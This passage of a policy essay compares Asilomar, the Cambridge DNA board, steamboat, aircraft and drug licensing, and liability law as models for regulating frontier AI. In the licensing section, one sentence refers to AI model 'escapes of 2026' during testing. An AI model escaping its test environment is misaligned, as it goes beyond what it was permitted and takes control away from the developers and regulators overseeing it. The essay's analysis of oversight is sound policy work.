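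That evening a panel of lawyers spoke. One, Roger Dworkin, described negligence lawsuits and suggested that the US Secretary of Labor might end up with the final say over laboratory rules. Fredrickson writes that the scientists then resolved to unite. The organisers drafted a statement overnight, and the participants argued over it all morning. Berg called for the final vote after the lunch bell had rung. Four or five people voted against the statement, including Cohen, who protested that he couldn't support wording he had not seen, and James Watson, who had helped to start the moratorium and now wanted it to end.

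### Matching containment to risk

The statement's central principle was that the strictness of containment should match the estimated risk. It set out four levels.

| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
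| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria | Gloves; air pressure that keeps air flowing inwards; bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making the most dangerous germs resistant to further antibiotics | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated waste, bacteria proven to grow only in the laboratory |

The requirement for weakened bacteria, or "biological containment", was the most inventive part. Filters and airlocks can fail, but an organism that cannot survive outside the laboratory is unlikely to cause an epidemic even if it escapes. A few experiments remained off limits, including work with toxin genes or with DNA from highly dangerous germs. The participants expected to revise these restrictions as they learned more, and the statement recommended annual meetings to do so.

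They agreed on much less about compliance. The organisers dropped a section of their draft, apparently about monitoring, partly because the participants had never discussed it. Berg and colleagues explain that the organisers instead attached an outline of a possible monitoring scheme to their report.

### Whom the NIH guidelines bound

The NIH, the main American funder of biomedical research, adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. On 23 June 1976 it issued its own, stricter guidelines. These applied to the agency's own laboratories and to its grantees and contractors, and the agency planned to send copies to all of the roughly 25,000 grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Scientists who depended on NIH grants had good reason to comply, but companies spending their own money had no obligation to.

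Donald Fredrickson, the director who issued the guidelines, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were already "losing their hold on the scientists". Other federal research agencies adopted the guidelines, but a committee of officials concluded that only a new law could cover every laboratory in the country. Members of Congress introduced twelve bills in 1977 and 1978. Scientists lobbied hard against them and none passed, although many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

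### The Cambridge review board

On the day the guidelines came out, the Cambridge, Massachusetts, city council held an evening hearing on Harvard University's plan to build a special laboratory for the research. Mayor Alfred Vellucci told the university's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room would not understand their abbreviations (MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). After a second hearing, in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4, the two highest of the NIH's four levels of physical containment (Science for the People's *Current Opinion*). The council later extended the moratorium by three months. It also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board.

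In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), Sullivan explained why he had rejected two kinds of board. He thought that if he mixed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He decided against a board of biologists because they were the people in dispute and it would be very hard to find any without a settled view. He also mentioned the problem of letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest.

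He appointed nine residents instead. Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the city's health commissioner as chairman, an infectious disease physician, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, an academic from an environmental policy programme, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a former mayor, a former councillor and a member of a neighbourhood committee. Sullivan called them laymen. They were laymen in molecular biology, but several knew a good deal about public health, and the infectious disease physician had expertise that was scarce at Asilomar. A British bacteriologist there had asked one panel which of its members had handled germs that cause epidemics, and the members admitted that they had too little experience.

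The board focused mainly on a narrow question, whether research at the P3 level could harm public health in the city. It could hire consultants and ask the universities for laboratory plans and reports from their internal safety committees. According to the National Academies' *Agriculture and the Undergraduate*, it spent 75 hours on hearings and another 25 on its own discussions. On some evenings researchers explained their plans, and on others supporters of rival safety rules debated in public.

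The board recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with additions. Cambridge would have its own five-member biohazards committee and inspect laboratories regularly. Universities would have to train laboratory workers in safety and put technicians' representatives on their safety committees, a requirement that the National Library of Medicine notes went beyond the federal rules. In February 1977, the council adopted the recommendations as an ordinance, which could bind laboratories that took no federal money. George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, both praised the board's work to The Harvard Crimson.

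People who understand a risk often have a stake in the decision, and Sullivan's method is a reasonable answer to that problem. At Asilomar the same people supplied the evidence and judged it, whereas in Cambridge experts gave evidence and residents with no career in the field weighed it. The residents did not need scientific expertise, because each side's experts had a strong incentive to point out weaknesses in the other's case.

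The method depended on competent scientists being willing to testify against the research, and on the riskier experiments stopping while the board deliberated. The board also had a question it could finish answering, and the council had the power to act on the answer. The board's success is harder to judge than the praise implies, because the feared epidemic never came anywhere, so nobody knows whether the board would have recognised a real danger. A similar board for frontier AI would need the power to demand a company's test results, since much of the evidence is in private hands. It might also have to work faster, because the company could otherwise replace the model before the board reported.

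### Three readings of the same events

Asilomar's admirers have good evidence for their view. Ambitious scientists in a competitive field stopped promising work without being ordered to. Fredrickson, who had to defend the guidelines against critics on every side, still thought the scientists' first response, to pause and then proceed cautiously, was right for an uncertain risk.

The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We've Been Here Before*, argue that the biologists' self-policing was only a small part of a much longer process. Cambridge and several other American cities held hearings and debated local rules, and none simply accepted the scientists' recommendations. Aidinoff and Kaiser also cite scholars who criticised Asilomar's organisers for inviting almost nobody but life scientists. On this reading, self-regulation narrowed the question to laboratory accidents and kept the public out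 until local politicians intervened.

The narrow agenda left out the real danger that a government might deliberately use the technology to do harm. The Soviet Union sent five scientists to Asilomar, and in the same decade it was building a secret weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. Discussing weapons at Asilomar would probably not have stopped that programme.

Less obviously, the narrow guest list also made the rules too strict. Fredrickson regretted that the guidelines were written without consulting more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to cause an epidemic. Two British scientists had presented evidence on this at Asilomar, but the debate moved too quickly for most participants to take it in. The rules barely changed until January 1979, when a revision exempted many experiments. Opponents of regulation can therefore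 draw a third lesson, that alarmed experts held up valuable research for years over a danger that never appeared. That is a fair criticism of how slowly the NIH changed its rules, but a weaker one of the 1974 moratorium, because the biologists could not have known then what they knew by 1979.

The record supports a more limited claim than any of these. Scientists could start a pause on their own, but it was weakening within about two years. The NIH then used its control of research funding to keep the precautions in place, and only legislation could extend them to everyone.

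### The case for several analogies at once

Aidinoff and Kaiser think policymakers go wrong by relying on one famous episode, usually the Manhattan Project or Asilomar. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, a shorter version of their chapter published in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses recombinant DNA alongside nuclear secrecy and the polygraph.

Nuclear secrecy shows that controls on information can backfire. When American physicists began withholding papers on nuclear fission, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov noticed the gap in the journals and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible. After the war the government classified whole categories of nuclear research by default. Officials then used the secrecy against their critics, whose lawyers often could not see the evidence.

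The polygraph, or "lie detector", records changes in the body, such as blood pressure, while a person answers questions. American judges distrusted it from the 1920s on, and scientists repeatedly told them they were right. Employers used it anyway, and in 1983 a congressional research office estimated that organisations outside the federal government gave more than a million tests a year to decide whom to employ. Issues in Science and Technology calls this spread "unchecked" and sees facial recognition spreading in the same way. The word is a little too strong, since Congress barred most private employers from using the test in 1988, though that was more than sixty years after the courts had rejected it.

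Each case draws attention to something the other two do not. Someone who thinks only of the bomb will worry about national security and may overlook a faulty product that costs people their jobs, while someone who thinks only of Asilomar may forget that a technology can spread through ordinary sales, with no scientific community able to halt it. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude from all three that self-policing is not enough, that people outside the research community must share in oversight, and that reviews must be repeated.

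Using several analogies is better than using one, but it doesn't remove the problem of selection. The same two historians chose all three cases, and all three support the same conclusions. Barnett's standard for evidence from analogies would also require cases in which a profession policed itself successfully, or in which public involvement made the rules worse. The historians' claim that Cambridge's ordinance helped make the city a centre of biotechnology should also be treated with caution, because companies already had an obvious reason to settle near Harvard and MIT. Cambridge does show that strict local rules need not drive an industry away.

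### Asilomar in the AI debate

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers and others to the same conference centre, where they agreed on 23 "Asilomar AI Principles". These were much more general than the 1975 statement, which specified what kind of laboratory an experiment needed. One principle, for example, is that developers should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety. No funding agency made the AI principles a condition of its grants.

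The institute's open letter of March 2023 was closer to the one that Berg's committee published in 1974. The 2023 letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months while they and outside experts worked out safety rules. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. It also said that society had paused other dangerous technologies, and its examples included human cloning and inherited changes to human genes, but not recombinant DNA. No leading laboratory stopped. Berg and his colleagues had offered to defer their own experiments, whereas most of those who signed in 2023 were asking other people to stop. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company that July.

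AI companies have borrowed more from the 1975 statement than from the moratorium. In 2023 Anthropic introduced "AI Safety Levels", modelled loosely on laboratory biosafety levels, which require stricter safeguards for more capable models. Like the Asilomar statement, they match containment to risk, although the company assesses its own models. When scientists, ethicists and others gathered at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, they discussed AI mainly for its effects on biology. The biologists' example can support the 2026 calls to slow frontier AI only if the conditions that made the biologists' restraint possible also exist in the AI industry.

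Public money paid for most recombinant DNA research, so the NIH could turn a consensus among scientists into a condition of its grants. Investors and customers pay for frontier AI. A government could attach safety conditions to its AI purchases, but a company with enough other customers could decline the contracts.

Nobody had the authority to enforce the 1974 moratorium, but biologists make their reputations by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation. The NIH later built on this by asking journal editors to have authors describe their containment measures. An AI company, however, can profit from a model without revealing how it was trained. A pause in AI would be easier to police in one respect, because frontier models depend on data centres that a government can find, while biologists could work with recombinant DNA on an ordinary laboratory bench.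 Someone would still need the legal power to stop the training, a condition missing from RAND's comparison with genetic engineering.

When the biologists met in 1975, the new technique had no practical applications, and a pause delayed their work and perhaps let others make a discovery first. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and by 1977 General Electric held three patents and molecular biologists were briefing Wall Street, according to Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*. If Berg had asked for a moratorium then, some of his colleagues would have had to consider their investors. Frontier AI companies already have investors to consider, and each can expect to lose customers to rivals if it pauses. The Cambridge ordinance is a better precedent for them than the 1974 moratorium because it did not rely on anyone's willingness to give up a profit. Biotechnology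 companies set up in the city and worked under its rules.

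## Steamboats, aircraft and medicines as models for licensing AI

The Cambridge ordinance let laboratories work as long as they met the city's conditions. Licensing is stricter, because a firm may not begin until an official has approved its product or activity. American law has required such approval for steamboats since 1838, for aircraft since the 1920s and for new medicines since 1938. Aircraft and medicines are familiar models for frontier AI. In 2023 the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and Amodei modeled his plan for a government veto over releases on the aircraft regulator. Steamboats come up less often, but their accidents before and after a licensing law are unusually well recorded.

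### Steamboat boilers

Commercial steamboats began running on the Hudson in 1807, and within a decade boiler explosions were killing people. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths by 1848. Most explosions happened at or near a dock. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the engine's main shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped, while the fire kept burning. As the water level fell, the fire overheated the exposed metal and weakened it. Crews knew that low water led to explosions, but they didn't know why.

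In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* blew up at Memphis and killed about 60 people. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to investigate. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, this was the first private research the federal government had funded. The researchers built a small glass boiler to watch the water, and blew up other boilers in a quarry. Their experiments refuted two popular theories, that water in the boiler broke down into hydrogen, which exploded, and that water injected into an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst it. The more water they injected, the further the pressure fell, and a slow rise in pressure proved as deadly as a sudden one. The Institute recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties.

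Congress passed no steamboat safety law until July 1838, three months after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. The *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers* required owners seeking a licence to get certificates from inspectors who were appointed by the local federal judge and had no stake in making boilers. Judges struggled to find anyone who met that condition and understood boilers, as Lindsey explains in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026). The Act prescribed no test. An inspector examined the boiler, gave his opinion on whether it was "sound and fit for use", and collected five dollars from the owner. Langlois and colleagues consider even a thorough visual inspection essentially useless without a pressure test.

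In August 1852 the U.S. Congress gave passenger steamers a much more exact procedure:

1. The boiler's iron plates had to carry a stamp showing the maker and the quality of the iron.
2. The owner applied in writing to a local board of two inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers.
3. The inspectors filled the boiler with water under pressure. A new high-pressure boiler of standard size could run at up to 110 pounds per square inch, and to earn that rating it had to withstand 165.
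4. They checked the gauges, the safety valves and the water supply, which had to work whether or not the boat was moving.
5. They swore to a certificate, without which the customs collector could not license the boat.
6. The owner could employ only engineers and pilots whom the inspectors had licensed, for one year at a time.

Inspectors repeated the examination every year. If one board rejected a boat, the owner could not apply to another until he had dealt with the objections. Nine supervising inspectors, appointed by the President, oversaw the local boards and met at least once a year to make common rules. The government now paid the inspectors.

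An engineer who had campaigned for the law soon declared it a triumph in a letter that Scientific American printed as *The New Steamboat Law*. He claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries between January 1853, when the law took effect, and August, compared with about 500 in the same months of 1852. Comparing two years proves little, however, and counts of the earlier deaths vary. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the Act. The rates that Langlois and colleagues calculated imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852.

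Their rates are more useful because they account for the growth of traffic. Here are the averages for the eight years before and the eight years after each Act.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, before the first Act | 19.5 | 208 |
| 1839–46, after it | 9.7 | 74 |
| 1845–52, before the second Act | 8.7 | 96 |
| 1853–60, after it | 2.3 | 28 |

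On these figures the first Act looks almost as good as the second, since the death rate fell by 64 per cent after 1838 and by 71 per cent after 1852. But travel was getting safer anyway. Langlois and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the Acts from this trend with a regression:

log R = a + b·t + c·log(age) + d·log(load) + e·L

R is the number of explosions per million person-miles, t is time in years, "age" is the average age of the boats and "load" measures how many people they carried. L is 0 up to 1852 and 1 afterwards. The estimate for b is −0.176, so with age and load held constant the rate fell by about 16 per cent a year. The estimate for e is −1.05, so after the 1852 Act the rate was about 65 per cent lower than the other factors would predict. A similar term for the 1838 Act never made a significant difference.

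They also tested false dates for the second law. Dates of 1848 and 1850 showed no effect, and 1854 and 1856 showed a weaker one. This is decent evidence that something changed around 1852, though 36 annual figures can't prove that the law caused it. Pumps that worked while a boat was docked had spread in the years just before the Act, as had better gauges. The figures also leave out deaths from fires and from hitting submerged trees. Even so, the second Act probably saved many lives.

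The contrast between the two Acts is the most useful part of the history for AI. Both required a licence, so licensing alone does not explain the difference. The 1852 inspectors had something to measure and a minimum value that a boiler had to reach to pass. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal rules. Their regression does not test this, but the Franklin Institute's experiments had at least shown what was worth measuring. A government that is not ready to license frontier models could still pay for similar experiments.

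### Aircraft

On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. No controller was keeping them apart, and the pilots were relying on seeing each other. After further collisions, Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the FAA, in 1958 and gave it authority over the country's airspace. The Commerce Department had already started the agency's system for approving aircraft designs in the 1920s, so the collision explains why the agency was created but not why aircraft designs need approval.

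A manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety rules apply to a new design. If the aircraft has a feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The company then has to show that the design meets every rule, using calculations, ground tests and flight tests. The structure of a large airliner, for example, must bear one and a half times the heaviest load expected in service, the same margin that Congress chose for boilers in 1852. Engineers must also show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft would occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

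If the design passes, the FAA issues a *type certificate*. The company also needs a *production certificate*, which requires proof that its factory can build aircraft to the approved design. Each aircraft then gets its own *airworthiness certificate*. If a defect appears later, the FAA can order repairs or ground the whole fleet.

The FAA doesn't have enough experts to check everything itself, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work. Boeing's employees did this for the 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and investigators found that key FAA officials had not understood how powerful the software had become. An AI regulator would depend at least as much on the companies it regulates, because they employ so many of the people who understand frontier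 models.

### Medicines

Congress's first general drug law, passed in 1906, mostly regulated labels. Under that law, Lindsey writes, a seller who listed his ingredients truthfully could still claim to cure cancer, and the government had to find dangerous products after they were on sale. In 1937 an American company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing the mixture for safety. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. If the FDA did not object within a set period, usually 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

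The 1962 amendments came after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept it off the American market under the 1938 law by repeatedly asking for more evidence. The amendments tightened control over experiments on patients. They also required proof from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, although this had little to do with thalidomide. Drugs now needed the FDA's explicit approval, whereas its silence had previously counted as permission.

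A company developing a drug now starts with laboratory and animal tests. It then sends the FDA a plan for testing the drug on people and waits 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trials from starting. In Phase 1, researchers typically give the drug to 20 to 100 people to look for a safe dose. In Phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work, and in Phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to about 3,000 patients. The company submits all the results, and the FDA approves the drug for particular uses or refuses it. Doctors and companies keep reporting side effects after approval.

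As with the FAA, the disaster got the law passed but did not determine everything in it. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and had a bill ready. If a serious AI accident leads to legislation, much of it will presumably come from existing proposals, including some that have little to do with the accident.

### Applying the steps to a frontier model

| Step | Aircraft | Medicine | Frontier model |
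|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to start testing | Experimental certificate before test flights | Plan for human trials and a 30-day wait | No settled counterpart; a licence could cover training and internal use |
| Tests | Structure, systems and flight, against written limits | Three phases of trials | Tests for dangerous abilities, with no agreed pass mark |
| Approval | Type certificate for one design | Approval for named uses | A licence would cover uses that nobody has listed |
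| Production | Production certificate, then a check on each aircraft | Standards and inspections for factories | Copies are identical, but people can alter a downloaded one |
| After release | Repair orders and grounding | Side-effect reports and withdrawal | The company can update or switch off models on its own servers, but cannot recall downloaded weights |

Amodei's proposal concentrates on release, whereas drug and aircraft regulators also control testing, because tests can kill people. This part of the comparison fits frontier AI well, since the escapes of 2026 happened during testing and a licence that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent them. Approval before training is harder to design, because developers cannot fully predict what a model will be able to do. The regulator could still require a secure test environment, as the FDA requires a plan for protecting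 patients.

The lack of an agreed safety test is a more serious gap. A boiler has one main way to fail, and inspectors can test for it by applying more pressure than the boiler will meet in service. The nearest equivalent for AI is to test a model with its safeguards switched off, which shows what it might do if they fail. But no one has established how much ability to help a cyberattacker is too much, or how to calculate a failure rate like the one in a billion that aircraft engineers use. A licensing office would therefore have to rely largely on its inspectors' opinions, as steamboat regulation did in 1838.

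A company can release a model in stages, offering it to a few trusted customers before everyone else, but such a trial can miss harms that are rare or that come from deliberate attacks. In a drug trial, if a harm strikes each patient with probability p, the chance of seeing no case among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, so a trial of 3,000 patients without a single case rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only harms more common than about one in 1,000. Sample size is less of a problem for an AI company, which can run millions of automated tests. But the calculation also assumes that the people in the trial resemble those who will use the product later. Trusted customers have no reason to search for requests that make a model misbehave, as attackers do.

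A regulator must also decide what happens if it has not finished its review by the deadline. Under the 1938 rule the product goes on sale, while under the 1962 rule it stays off the market. A government power to block AI releases could follow either rule. The 1938 rule would suit an industry that releases new models every few months, but only if the agency had enough staff to find problems before the deadline.

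### Lindsey's case against SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, was a major attempt to regulate frontier AI before release. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and some modified versions of them. The bill would have required developers to secure a model against theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety plan before training it. Before release, they would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, and they could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. From 2026, they would also have needed a yearly independent audit. Developers would not have needed a licence, because no official had to approve the model.

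Lindsey, then a law student at Washington University in St. Louis, argues that the bill repeated mistakes from the industrial era. He compares its broad standards with those of the 1838 Act, and its definition of a covered model with the 1906 law's concern for ingredients. He also compares the presence of industry members on its board with the influence of large meatpackers over federal meat inspection. He concludes from the steamboat Acts that regulation needs technical detail, a central authority, and rules for both building and using a technology.

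The comparison with 1838 is only half right. "Unreasonable risk" is as open to interpretation as "sound and fit for use". But the 1838 Act left each inspector to his own opinion, while SB 1047 would have let one state agency write rules, with a Board of Frontier Models to oversee it. This is closer to the system of 1852, in which nine supervising inspectors made common rules and could report negligent local boards to the Treasury, although they may not have had enough power. Their role counts against Lindsey's claim that the 1852 system had no central regulatory body until Congress created one in 1871. He blames poor enforcement for the loss of the *Sultana*, an overloaded steamboat with a badly repaired boiler, which exploded in 1865 and killed about 1,700 people.

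Lindsey also overrates the 1871 law when he writes that steamboat safety needed no massive reform afterwards. In 1904 the *General Slocum* caught fire in New York and more than 1,000 people died, many of them wearing rotten life preservers. A federal inspector had approved the ship a few weeks earlier, so central authority evidently did not guarantee careful inspection.

Lindsey's criticism of the bill's thresholds is stronger. To be covered, a model had to exceed both the computing threshold and the cost threshold, and the agency could later change only the first. As computing gets cheaper, more models would cost less than $100 million and fall outside the law. Lindsey cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that needed about 3 per cent of the threshold computing yet beat frontier models from a few months earlier on one benchmark. The law would still have covered the most expensive models, but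 not cheaper ones that caught up with them. The comparison with ingredient labels is weaker, because the bill used computing power to decide which developers had duties and then required those developers to assess what their models could do.

Lindsey's other case supports the opposite conclusion. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, the "Red Flag Act", limited road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Legislators had steam engines of up to 14 tons in mind, but the same limits later applied to light motor cars. Parliament dropped the flag requirement and raised the speed limit in 1896. Critics blame the Act for the loss of Britain's lead in cars, though Lindsey concedes he has not tried to prove this.

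The Red Flag Act treated small vehicles like large ones, whereas California's SB 1047 had almost the opposite fault, because it exempted small models that might be dangerous. The bill also set no limit on what a model could do. Lindsey's cases thus support the complaint that it failed to make developers prove safety to the government before release, but also the complaint that it might have regulated too strictly and too early, and the two are hard to combine. He sensibly recommends expertise and regular revision, but these don't help a legislature decide whether to require a licence.

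### Dickinson's case for waiting

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have provoked wonder, then fear, then legislation, and that the resulting laws usually do more harm than good. His reasons are that legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, large companies shape the rules in their own favour, and agencies are slow to change outdated rules. He would rely on law that already applies to everyone, such as contract law, criminal law and the duty to pay for harm, and let judges adapt it case by case.

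The steamboat record partly supports Dickinson. Explosions were becoming rarer without effective regulation, and Langlois and colleagues could detect no effect from the hasty Act of 1838. But the 1852 Act apparently brought a large further improvement. Victims could have sued all along under the general law on which Dickinson relies, but few did. The 1852 Act also didn't require builders to give up steamboats, and traffic on the western rivers was higher in 1860 than in 1852.

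Licensing medicines can delay useful drugs or keep them off the market. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments to American drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the American market. Other researchers attribute part of the decline to causes that also affected countries without the new law. Regulators hear much less about the people who might have benefited from a delayed drug than about the victims of a bad one, because the people who missed out are hard to identify. Licensing AI would cause similar harm that is hard to see, particularly if it delayed models that help engineers repair security flaws.

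Dickinson also cites novels, comic books, film and video games as technologies that caused moral panics. Critics feared that these would corrupt people, which was always difficult to show. By contrast, deaths from a boiler explosion are easy to establish, and an inspector can test a boiler for weakness beforehand. The panics are good evidence about the risks of regulating AI companions or chatbots' opinions, but weaker evidence about the risks of regulating models that can break into computer systems.

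### Why the survivors are misleading

Supporters of licensing mostly cite regimes that still exist, which makes licensing look more reliable than it is. Suppose legislatures created 20 licensing regimes, of which 10 worked and 10 failed. If nine of the successes and three of the failures survived, the 12 survivors would have a success rate of 75 per cent, although the true rate was 50 per cent. A full count would include the 1838 Act, but anyone looking for a model today is far more likely to think of the FAA.

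A regime's survival doesn't prove that it succeeded either, because it can last by suiting the companies it regulates. The big meatpackers at first opposed federal inspection in 1906. According to Lindsey, they came to support it once taxpayers were to pay for it, because inspection would restore customers' confidence and make it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

Opponents of licensing also select their cases. People remember the Red Flag Act because it was ridiculous, while few people write about dull safety rules that worked. A fairer sample would also include technologies that became widespread without a new licensing agency, such as the Internet and biotechnology. In 1986 the White House decided that existing agencies could regulate most biotechnology products under existing laws. Neither technology caused a disaster on the scale that its early critics feared, though this may be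 due more to the technologies than to the rules.

Comparisons with the FAA and the FDA are also biased because people cite the agencies as they are now, while an AI licensing law would be a first attempt. The first federal steamboat law failed, and Congress took 14 years to replace it. After the drug law of 1906, Congress took 32 years to require companies to show that new drugs were safe before sale, and another 24 to require proof that they worked. Aviation's present safety record comes from a century of investigating crashes and correcting the rules after each one, and a new AI regulator would start without that experience.

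## Blasting, boilers and aircraft in liability law

Unlike licensing, which applies before a product can hurt anyone, tort law lets injured people sue whoever harmed them, and it needs no new statute or agency. English and American judges have extended it to a series of new machines, usually by asking which older danger each one resembled. The answer often decided whether victims had to prove carelessness. Lawyers now disagree about which older danger frontier AI resembles.

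### Negligence and strict liability

In a *negligence* case, the victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. To decide what care was reasonable, courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would have prevented. The American judge Learned Hand put the comparison into algebra in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

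B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. Suppose a radio costs $100 a year and removes a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing a $50,000 cargo. It saves $500 a year on average, so a shipowner who does without it is negligent.

Under *strict liability*, the victim has to prove only that the defendant's activity caused the harm. A company that has taken every precaution worth taking might still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 million of damage. Under negligence, the neighbours bear that remaining risk, which costs $10,000 on average. Strict liability moves it to the company, which then has a reason to stop if the activity earns less than $10,000. Strict liability applies mainly to defective products and to *abnormally dangerous activities*, which stay dangerous even when done with care.

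### Reservoirs, boilers and dynamite

In 1860 water from a new reservoir at a Lancashire cotton mill broke into old mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill's owner, John Rylands, had left the work to competent engineers and had not been careless himself, but the judges in *Rylands v Fletcher* made him pay for the damage. In 1866 Justice Blackburn argued from older cases in which a farmer had to pay for crops that his straying cattle ate, and a householder for filth that leaked from his privy into the cellar next door. He concluded that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. The House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, though Lord Cairns confined the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

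New York's courts faced a similar problem when a boiler exploded at a paper mill in Schuylerville and landed on the property of a neighbour, Harvey Losee. The judge at the first trial held the mill's owners liable whether or not they had been careless. An appeal court, in *Losee v. Saratoga Paper Co*, compared the boiler with a fire that a farmer lights to clear his land and that spreads to the next farm. The farmer is liable only if he was careless, and the court thought the same rule should apply to the mill. The state's Commission of Appeals agreed in *Losee v. Buchanan* in 1873, where Commissioner Earl declined to follow *Rylands*. He reasoned that society needs factories and machinery, and that a neighbour gets his compensation from the general prosperity and from his own right to run a boiler.

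Blackburn reasoned from cattle and the New York court from fire, but either comparison would have suited a boiler, since all three are useful things that a landowner keeps on his property and that can do damage next door. The comparisons therefore didn't settle the matter, and Earl's real reason was that he wanted industry to grow. His argument that Losee was compensated by sharing in the general prosperity is hard to accept, because people whose buildings were undamaged shared in it too.

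New York had already adopted the opposite rule for blasting. In *Hay v. Cohoes Company* (1849), men digging a canal with gunpowder threw rocks against a neighbour's house. The company had to pay even though nobody proved negligence, because the judges thought it better for one owner to give up a particular use of his land than for another to lose his property altogether. *Sullivan v. Dunham*, which Open Casebook's *Strict Liability* reprints, extended this rule to people on public highways. In June 1895 two contractors dynamited an elm, and the blast threw part of the stump 412 feet onto the highway, killing Annie Harten. In 1900 the state's highest court held the contractors and the landowner liable without proof of negligence.

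The judges in *Sullivan* distinguished blasting from boilers by saying that the force in Losee's case had escaped by accident, whereas blasters released theirs on purpose. But the blasters in Irvington intended only the explosion, not to throw a stump onto the road. The court also left an odd distinction in the law. A contractor was liable without proof of negligence if a blast threw a rock through a wall, but not if the shock wave cracked the same wall. New York abandoned this distinction in 1969, and Maine's highest court adopted strict liability in a 2009 blasting case, *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting*. Courts had come to care less about whether an object had crossed a boundary and more about whether careful work could remove the danger.

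### How aircraft lost their special status

Flying began under strict liability. In *Guille v. Swan* (1822), another case in the Open Casebook collection, a balloonist named Guille landed in a New York garden, and his balloon dragged about thirty feet over potatoes and radishes. More than 200 people then broke through the fences to help him or to look. The balloon did about $15 of the $90 damage, but Guille had to pay for all of it. The chief justice wrote that an aeronaut cannot steer and ought to expect a crowd.

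Pilots could steer early aeroplanes, but the planes often crashed. In 1922 a national commission that drafts model laws for the states proposed making aircraft owners strictly liable for all damage on the ground, and 23 states did so. In 1938 the first Restatement of Torts classed aviation as "ultrahazardous" because even a well-built and carefully flown plane might crash. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes the Restatements to summarise American case law. Judges do not have to follow them but often do. By 1943 the commission considered its model law obsolete, and by 1987 only six states still had the strict rule, which they applied to owners but not pilots.

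That year the Washington Supreme Court decided *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company*. A plane with a newly converted engine ran out of fuel and came down on the roof of Douglas Crosby's garage in West Seattle, causing $3,199.89 of damage. Justice Callow, writing for a majority of five, held that Crosby had to prove negligence. He cited statistics showing that flying was far safer than driving, as well as extensive federal regulation, steady improvements in the technology, and the fact that aviation had become an ordinary part of modern life.

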